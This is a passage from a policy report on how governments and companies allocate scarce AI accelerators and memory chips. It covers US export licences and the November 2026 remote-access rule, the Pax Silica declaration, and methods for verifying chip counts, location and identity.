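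A voluntary agreement on memory would be less coercive than an order, but it would also be risky because the act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could then discuss who should get chips, with officials present, while a court was considering whether they had already been coordinating illegally.

South Korea could do more than any other country to redirect memory chips, but its government appears to have only monitored the market and promoted new factories. Ordering Korean exporters to put foreign hospitals ahead of their best customers would cost the government money and win it few votes.

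### Buying Chinese memory

Buyers who cannot get memory from the big three can turn to Chinese makers, chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) for DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) for NAND. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies that the US government believes support China's military. The Financial Times reported in late June that Apple was seeking American approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*).

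Apple did not legally need that approval. It was negotiating with both companies for memory to use in devices sold in China, according to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). Its chief executive, Tim Cook, still appealed to officials, including the Treasury secretary, to soften the political reaction, and some in the administration objected to giving Apple any leeway. In *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the blacklist "self-imposed shackles" on American industry. Qi writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but Apple's lobbying does suggest that the list restricts buyers it does not legally bind.

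The purchases also carry risks. If American companies came to rely on CXMT, China could cut them off in a later dispute, as it cut off Nexperia's customers. Their orders would also help pay for the growth of a company that the Pentagon considers a military supplier. Supporters can answer that phones sold in China are a limited case, and that every chip Apple buys from CXMT leaves one more from other suppliers for someone else.

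CXMT sued the Pentagon in August over its place on the list, according to AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026). In October it reportedly refused to sell to Apple for less than the big three were charging. Analysts thought it might be saving its limited capacity for Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *CXMT refuses to supply Apple with lower-priced memory chips*, though this account is third-hand and deserves some caution. No deal had become public by early December. If the account is right, price and scarce capacity, in addition to American politics, had become obstacles to a deal.

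### Unused powers and the four signs of control

The wording of a law shows who may act, which companies must obey, when the power ends and where those companies can appeal. By its wording, the EU's crisis procedure shows few signs of control. Buyers qualify through conduct related to the shortage, namely serving a critical sector and having taken precautions. The ordinary market continues alongside the scheme, and the emergency measures end automatically. A factory gets a hearing before it receives a priority order, and the 2023 act requires the Commission to report on the crisis to Parliament at least every three months.

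The proposed powers to collect data and require stocks before a crisis look less restrained. They need no Council vote and have no fixed end, though the Commission may lift a sector's "risk-prone" label once companies have dealt with the risk. The Defense Production Act is harder to judge. Congress has to renew most of it, but has kept it in force, with changes, for most of the years since 1950, and powers that are routinely renewed can last as long as permanent ones.

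The American and European rules do little for customers whose chips go to somebody else. A laptop maker has no right to a hearing before a priority order diverts its chips, and a small one may not even learn why its delivery was late. An auditor could help by checking how suppliers spread the losses among customers without priority orders, which neither law regulates closely.

Other effects appear only when officials use a power or threaten to use it. Raimondo obtained data in 2021 without compelling anyone, and Apple sought approval that it did not legally need. In both cases companies acted on what they thought the government might do next. Neither case involved a formal order, so an auditor would also need to review informal pressure, as the GATT panel did with Japan's requests to its chipmakers.

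Using these powers also shows how other governments react. The Commission and the member states rehearsed a chip disruption in 2025, and the Commission plans to publish detailed crisis procedures by mid-2027. A rehearsal can uncover slow paperwork or missing contacts, but it is much less likely to predict retaliation, which caused most of the damage to carmakers in the Nexperia case.

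## Export licences and alliances as allocation between countries

The United States already rations AI accelerators between countries without owning any of them. Its export rules cover advanced accelerators made in the United States and those made with American technology abroad, such as in Taiwan. For some destinations, the seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. When chips are scarce, the officials who grant or refuse licences help decide who gets the chips. But a licence only permits a sale, and the buyer still has to find a seller, as countries did with their "hunting licences" for copper in the 1950s.

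### National quotas that nobody enforced

The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Close allies could buy advanced chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, the Commerce Department's export office, would normally refuse sales to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Every other country had an allocation, and officials would approve sales by default until the country had used it up, then refuse any more.

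American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Diffusion Rule let small orders through without counting them against a country's allocation. The limit was 26.9 million TPP, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

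A university that wanted a few hundred chips could still have bought them after its country had reached the limit. Larger buyers would have had a reason to hurry, because one company's order could use up the allowance before a local rival applied. Chinese supermarket managers behaved similarly when they could see their distribution centre running low.

Big cloud companies could avoid the national quotas by applying for a trusted status, which came with its own limits. An American company with this status and a million advanced chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any other single country, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place the remaining 250,000.

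Industry and American allies protested against the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The quotas therefore left no record of how governments behave when they reach a national limit on chips.

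The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, some Chinese companies could apparently buy advanced chips through offices outside China. About a year after dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said in unusual weekend guidance that it would require licences for such sales, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It was unclear how many chips had shipped by then.

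### American customers first

In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some chips to China, provided American buyers did not have to wait for theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials had previously presumed they should refuse such sales, but would now judge each application on its merits if the seller met several conditions.

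The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that making chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The total computing power of a chip model shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

The condition on delays is weakest in the most severe shortages because the rule doesn't specify a normal lead time. If every customer has to wait a year for accelerators, a seller can argue that a year is normal.

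The cap is also looser than it looks, because it counts all American sales since the model's launch. If American customers had bought 800,000 of a chip before switching to a newer one, the seller could still ship 400,000 of the old model to China.

Before each shipment leaves the country, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples to check that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. The rule does not require an outside audit of whether American customers had to wait for their chips. For that, the department relies on the seller's own certificate and data, which it says it will routinely verify.

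### Whether exports leave fewer chips at home

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department on the day the January rule took effect. In the *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he welcomed the rule's "America First" condition but worried that the DRAM shortage would undermine it. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips both use HBM3E memory. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered far more H200s than Nvidia had available, so filling their orders could take memory from American buyers.

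Moolenaar had found a real gap, because the certificate does not mention memory. It covers delays to the seller's own American customers and the use of "foundry capacity", which usually means factories that make processors for other companies. Nvidia could buy HBM3E for H200s bound for China and leave AMD short. AMD's American customers would then wait longer, but Nvidia would not have broken its promise about its own American customers.

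CNAS argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. It notes that in March, when uncertainty over licences had stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. The older and newer chips also compete for HBM and packaging. CNAS therefore doubts that any company could credibly certify that its exports to China do not reduce the supply for American buyers.

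Nvidia's decision is good evidence that exports competed with domestic supply in the spring of 2026, but they don't always. Suppose there is enough HBM for 100 accelerators a month. If American buyers want 120, every accelerator sold abroad is one fewer for them. If they want only 80, a seller can export 20 without delaying any American orders. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make, so the first case is much closer to recent conditions.

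Exports to allies are different, according to CNAS, because most of them go to data centres that American companies are building abroad. An accelerator in a Norwegian data centre may serve customers in Texas. If the US government kept all the chips at home, American companies might run out of data centres with enough electricity to power them.

Some members of Congress back the GAIN AI Act, which would bar sales of chips above 4,800 TPP to foreign buyers until American demand had been met, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). With demand at three times supply, a strict reading of that rule could stop foreign sales for years. The rule would also encourage American companies to exaggerate their orders, since each extra order would keep chips away from foreign rivals.

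Supporters of limited sales to China argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the development of Chinese chips. CNAS replies that the Chinese government is already spending billions on its own chips and will keep doing so regardless of what Nvidia sells. If CNAS is right, selling chips to China gains the United States little influence, but refusing to sell them also has less effect on Chinese plans.

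### Chips in exchange for investment

In early March 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg reported on a draft US rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, including allies. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026).

| Size of order | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
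| Up to 1,000 chips | Simpler review, with a possible exemption if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software to stop them from joining large clusters |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Close to 200,000 | Possible visits by American inspectors |
| Over 200,000 for one company in one country | Security commitments and "matching" investment in American AI |

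The chips were Nvidia's GB300s, or others with equivalent power. For the largest orders, Reuters wrote that a foreign government might have to offer either investment or security assurances, while Bloomberg wrote that it would need both. The draft did not say how much investment would count as matching.

Security assurances concern what happens to the chips, whereas an investment requirement does nothing to stop diversion. It would not relieve the shortage either. Reuters described the investment as going into American AI data centres, which would also need scarce accelerators.

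A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position, and on 13 March a government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at a Washington think tank, agreed that the rule could help prevent diversion, but he thought its worldwide reach suggested that the Trump administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". The Biden administration's own rule had also covered most of the world, but it exempted close allies.

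The United States had already made a similar bargain on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Fudan University notes that the Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and had promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Other governments could easily conclude that the investment bought the chips, although the timing does not prove it.

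### The November rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced accelerators can rent time on them in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published for inspection on 16 November and in force since the 19th, restricts such rentals and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Like other recent American documents, it uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else says AI, because a presidential order told agencies to change the name. The term covers ordinary AI chips and software, not only superintelligence in the usual sense.

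Sellers now need a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. At 16,000 TPP each, 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The new threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders.

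The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work as if they were one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by renting a Chinese company 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings. The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies a year after buying its accelerators, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already renting to them at that scale have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

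Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because American officials see a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate licence requirement, except for sales that involve only companies the US government has approved in advance.

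| Situation | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys accelerators for a data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| An American company buys the same chips for the site next door | No, but the supplier must report the sale |
| The American company then rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI company | Yes |
| A large German data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No |
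| The German data centre rents 1,000 to a Chinese retailer, only to recommend products to shoppers | No, but the supplier must report the arrangement |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries. A Malaysian competitor may wait months for a licence, or never get one, while an American company opens a data centre nearby. The US government can argue that it has more legal power over American companies and can punish them more easily if they cheat. But because the exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than its record, it favours a careless American company over a careful Malaysian one.

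The rule also affects companies that design chips and pay a factory such as TSMC to make them. Factories must treat many advanced processors as restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is from certain countries. A factory now needs a licence to deliver restricted chips anywhere if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

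The rule does not cover ordinary memory, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the data-centre control excludes HBM sold separately. CNAS had proposed in May that the government allow HBM sales only to approved chip designers. Because few companies buy HBM separately, a list of approved designers would be fairly easy to enforce, but whoever kept it would decide which companies in the world could make accelerators.

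### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but its press release describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

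The law firm also doubts that the department has the legal power for everything in the rule. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules because nothing was shipped to the customer. It had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the bill passed the House but has not become law, and that its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls did not cover such access.

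The department now says that some of these rentals have been illegal for years. In October 2023 it banned exports to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim that this phrase had always covered rented computing power. The department's position is somewhat narrower than the article suggests, because it applies only to cases where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Still, companies that relied on the earlier advice are now being told to report themselves.

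Recipients of scarce chips can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one whose meaning changes later. A data-centre operator in Johor that checked the rules in 2024, followed them and signed a five-year contract could now lose its customer and face a penalty.

### Pax Silica

Members of an alliance could also share chips by promising to supply one another in a shortage. The United States announced the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply of silicon and other minerals for chips and AI, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The joint memory projects that the United States was seeking in May 2026 would increase supply but would not determine who got the chips.

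Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today reprints the declaration and the accompanying American statement. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security and call protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". According to a footnote, some of them use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

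The declaration does not set up a stock of chips, a formula for sharing them, an audit or a way to appeal. It does not oblige South Korea to sell memory to India in a shortage, or the United States to license accelerators for Singapore. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but do not say how much access or on what terms.

They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, cooperation along the supply chain, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI. The groups on supply chains and hubs could one day draft a sharing agreement, since a hub might hold stocks, but the declaration does not commit them to this or define a hub.

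The declaration expresses concern that hostile countries might gain "undue economic leverage" over the signatories. It does not mention the signatories' leverage over one another, which became clear within days. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department named it as a place with a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule took effect three days later and also introduced the licence requirement for the Emirates and the new obstacles for Israeli chip designers.

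American officials could reply that membership was never a promise of free trade in chips, and that chips can be smuggled through an ally's ports even if its government is trustworthy. Singapore and Malaysia are major trading hubs, so goods can pass through them without either government knowing the final user. But if membership does not improve access to chips, the other members have less reason to accept American rules in return for it. CNAS sees Pax Silica as a way for allies to coordinate investments so that they do not all build the same factories and neglect other parts of the supply chain. That would be useful, and governments could probably agree on it more easily than on who should get fewer chips in a shortage.

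### The case for conditions

Whoever allocates chips needs some idea of who will use them. Before the November rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest, and many of their data centres served customers in China. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A reserve that gave Malaysia chips for local hospitals and universities would fail if the recipients could secretly rent them to someone else.

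The US government's main fear is that Chinese companies will use the computing power to train AI that helps with weapons, spying or cyberattacks. CNAS adds that chips can help the Chinese military even if the military never uses them. If a Chinese online retailer runs on imported accelerators, it leaves more of China's own scarce chips for the military.

An audit could not answer that argument. Even if inspectors found every exported H200 where it should be, being used to recommend products to shoppers, CNAS could still object that the sale had freed other chips for military use. People who hold this view will want a limit on the total number of chips, however good the inspections are.

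### Objections from buyers, partners and Chinese scholars

Data-centre operators object mainly to the information they have to collect. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a supplier may need to know who its customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing power, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule treats the gap as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

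The Fudan scholars Yao Xu and Li Chenyao had described the same problem in March. A company may lose its chips unless it names its customers, who may leave if it does. They also argue that inspections by American officials would turn data centres in other countries into something like American enclaves. Both points concern the draft that the government later withdrew, and some of their claims about how it would have worked were guesses. But the November rule requires much of the disclosure they predicted.

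They see the United States as becoming a gatekeeper that charges the rest of the world for access to AI. That describes the investment condition in the March draft well, but it fits the November rule less well because that rule requires information and cooperation instead of money. The complaint is also less convincing because the Chinese government had blocked Nexperia's chips a few months earlier to put pressure on the Dutch.

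In their Fudan article, Yao and Li expect American controls to split the world into two camps, one dependent on American technology and the other forced to develop its own. CNAS also expects a rival Chinese system, but believes that selling chips to China would help build it. Who is right depends on whether Chinese companies would spend less on their own chips if they could buy American ones. Neither the article nor the CNAS paper offers much evidence on that.

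Partner governments say less in public, though their protests helped to end the Diffusion Rule. Malaysia chose to do some of the checking itself. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. This may help Malaysian buyers, because American officials deciding on licences will consider how well each of the five countries controls exports and cooperates with the United States, according to The National Law Review (2026).

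### How much control the licences give

Licences make access to chips depend on conduct that has little to do with the shortage. Concern about diversion explains much, but not all, of this. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, so a Thai maker of car parts could lose US sales because of how a data centre in Bangkok rented out its chips. The March draft would have gone further by asking for investment.

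Buyers also have few alternatives. The American rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so buying from a factory in another country rarely helps, and the November rule makes it harder for some companies to design their own chips. The remaining alternative is a Chinese accelerator. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls, with penalties that include prison. A country that the United States refused chips could take that risk, rent computing power from an American company or go without.

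The controls have no end date. The condition that American customers come first would matter less once chips became plentiful, because sellers could easily meet it. The licence requirements for the five countries would stay until the department removed them. They are based on the risk of diversion, which could outlast the shortage by many years.

Buyers can check very little of how the department decides. It considers applications case by case and keeps them confidential, so a Thai company that is refused cannot compare its treatment with that of an Indonesian rival. The company can appeal, but only within the same department. The public may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. The department will know far more about the buyers, because suppliers that use the exemption for American companies have to report each buyer, product and quantity to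 it every month.

Bills in Congress would let legislators review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, according to Tang. This would give Congress a check on the Commerce Department, but legislators answer to American voters, and buyers in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil have no vote in choosing them.

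## Checking where chips went: counts, location and use

Anyone who hands out scarce chips, whether a licensing office or a future reserve, needs to know if the recipients kept their promises. Inspectors can count a recipient's chips, check that they are the ones it received, find out where they are and examine what they compute. Counting takes little more than access to the building and honest paperwork. Finding out what a chip computes is much harder, and most of the methods researchers have proposed for it are not ready.

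### Counting the chips

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a site should hold with the material they find there. They call this a material balance, and it works for chips too:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − releases

Suppose a distributor in a sharing scheme starts the year with 20,000 accelerators, receives 50,000 and passes on 55,000. It should have 15,000 left. If inspectors count 14,700, 300 are missing.

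A gap does not prove theft. Nuclear accounts rarely balance exactly, because instruments can't measure uranium perfectly. Chips can be counted exactly, but some break, and staff scrap them or send them back. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre running 15,000 accelerators would replace about 68 a year, so ordinary failures would not explain a gap of 300. Inspectors could also ask to see the broken chips.

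The balance is only as accurate as the figures for receipts and releases. A distributor that had diverted 300 chips could record receiving 49,700 chips instead of 50,000, and its books would match the count. Inspectors would therefore have to compare its receipts with its suppliers' shipping records, and its releases with its customers' records. They would still miss the diversion if a supplier and the distributor falsified their records together.

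At a large site, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose the owner claims to have 10,000 chips but 100 are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being there. If inspectors check 300, the chance that they find them all is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

The same 300 checks would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips if 1,000 were missing, because the chance of finding a gap depends mainly on the share of chips missing. Small thefts are much harder to find. If only 10 of the 10,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would find a gap about 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 2,600 chips to raise that to 95 percent. If the main concern is large diversions, inspectors can therefore check small samples and do a full count wherever they find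 a gap.

Even a full count shows only which chips were there on the day of the inspection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Inspectors would have to return unannounced to discover that the chips were gone.

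A material balance also covers only declared stock. The IAEA's early inspections focused on declared facilities, which helped Iraq hide a nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities.

No one has a complete starting inventory of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located the data centres for only 15 percent of all the chips, although it looked only for large ones. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly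 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings.

This gap would be a serious problem for a worldwide treaty or a compute reserve, because unknown chips could undermine either. It would matter less for a modest emergency reserve, which would only need to track the chips it had released. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, especially smuggled ones with no formal records.

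### Serial numbers and registries

If inspectors counted accelerators without checking serial numbers, an owner with two data centres could show them 5,000 at one and then truck the same 5,000 to the other before the next visit. Accelerators have serial numbers on the outside, and advanced ones also contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity electronically. A registry that listed every serial number, owner and site would let inspectors detect the double counting. Seven of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry.

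The US Commerce Department has no such registry. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not what each site holds now. Only certain approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A full registry would be hard to maintain because Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, large distributors and scattered small resellers. Many of these companies are foreign and might not report their sales unless their own governments required it.

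Serial numbers can also be faked. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the smugglers replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors could detect this kind of fraud by switching the machines on and using the chips' keys to verify their identity, though that takes longer than reading labels.

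Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much, and the government could lend replacements. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but that is their own judgement and nobody has tried the method on chips. An international scheme would probably need neutral collection points, because many governments would object to sending scarce chips to an American embassy.

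Video is a cheaper substitute for a visit. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and inspectors could install similar ones in a data centre. They could also watch live video from an employee's camera and direct the employee through the building. Since AI can now generate convincing live video, inspectors would have to make unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

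### Where memory could be counted

Ordinary memory is much harder to track. Individual DRAM chips usually carry a part number and batch code, but no serial number that a later buyer could look up. Brokers resell them, and manufacturers solder them into phones and cars. Inspectors could count memory at four points on its way to the user.

| Point | What inspectors could count | What they would miss |
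|---|---|---|
| Factory | Finished wafers and the working dies on each | Which customers eventually get the chips |
| Packaging plant | Finished chips, by type and batch | Resale by brokers |
| Module assembler | Modules, each with a stored serial number | Memory that goes directly into phones and cars, and altered serial numbers |
| Server or other product | The modules installed, which software can list | Modules that someone removes after the check |

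Counting chips at the factory would be the most complete method, because three companies make most of the world's DRAM, but it would also produce output figures that could help those companies collude. Counting modules is less work than counting chips. A typical 64-gigabyte server module carries 40 DRAM chips, so 1,000 servers with 16 modules each contain 16,000 modules but 640,000 chips.

A company could easily fool an auditor who tracks only the reserve's own memory chips, because one chip can replace another. Suppose a carmaker tells a reserve that it needs a million chips but really needs 700,000. It already has 600,000 on order from its usual suppliers, so the reserve gives it the other 400,000. The carmaker puts all of the reserve's chips into cars and sells 300,000 of its own at a profit. The inspectors would find every reserve chip where it should be. To discover the resale, they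 would have to compare all the memory chips the carmaker bought, including its private purchases, with the number of cars it built, which is far more intrusive than checking one delivery.

HBM is easier to track. Only the three big DRAM makers produce it, and nearly all the leading accelerators go through TSMC's advanced packaging lines. If a plant receives 800,000 HBM stacks and puts eight into each accelerator, it should produce about 100,000 accelerators, minus some lost to scrap. After that, inspectors can track the HBM by tracking the accelerators, because removing it is impractical.

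### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server in a known place can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* cannot be more than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server 2 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment adds delays. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position, since the chip must be within the distance calculated for each one.

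A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore places a chip within 200 kilometres, but that area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the reply does not prove which country the chip is in. It does rule out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there through ordinary fibre would take at least 15 milliseconds. This is enough for many purposes, and CNAS considers the lack of precision an advantage because it reveals less about the owner.

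The method is cheap compared with the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the software work at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year, or $25,000 a year per server. Engineers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies. Making it look closer is harder, but an owner with a fast private line can do it if the auditors assume that replies take the slow, roundabout routes of the ordinary internet. Auditors can avoid this error by assuming that replies travel at the fastest speed physics allows, though this enlarges the circles within which the chip could be. An attacker who took over one of the timing servers could also falsify its measurements.

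A missing reply is more difficult to interpret. A chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method would miss a diversion in transit. Some data centres are deliberately kept off the internet, and CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. An auditor who treated every chip that failed to reply as smuggled would accuse many honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) listed false alarms among the open research questions, along with accuracy in different regions and how to handle millions of chips.

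The auditors must also know that the right chip is responding. If an owner with the right laboratory equipment extracted a chip's secret key, it could use a decoy in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. Its program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. The program starts from a new random number each time, so a decoy cannot replay an old response.

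Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s, with 480 runs in all. It identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time when they used the better of two runs. The result is promising, but the test was small and did not try to locate the chips. A real system would have to tell apart millions of chips, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip is moved, ages or runs at a different temperature.

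Another problem is that each run of the program took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal needs only 2 milliseconds to travel 200 kilometres and back. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that timing is a weakness and that making the method secure would take repeated attempts to break it.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

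Nvidia already offers free software, Fleet Intelligence, which data centres install themselves. It lists their chips, monitors their health and can show where they are. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and publishes its code so that customers can see what it collects. The software can also check each day that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can list the older H100 and H200 chips but cannot verify their identity in this way.

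When the software was optional, a smuggler could simply decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia, however, reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

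TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not announced any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate. It may not need penalties, because in a shortage it can sell to other customers instead. A private seller can therefore use scarcity to make recipients accept an audit without any public body deciding what the audit should cover.

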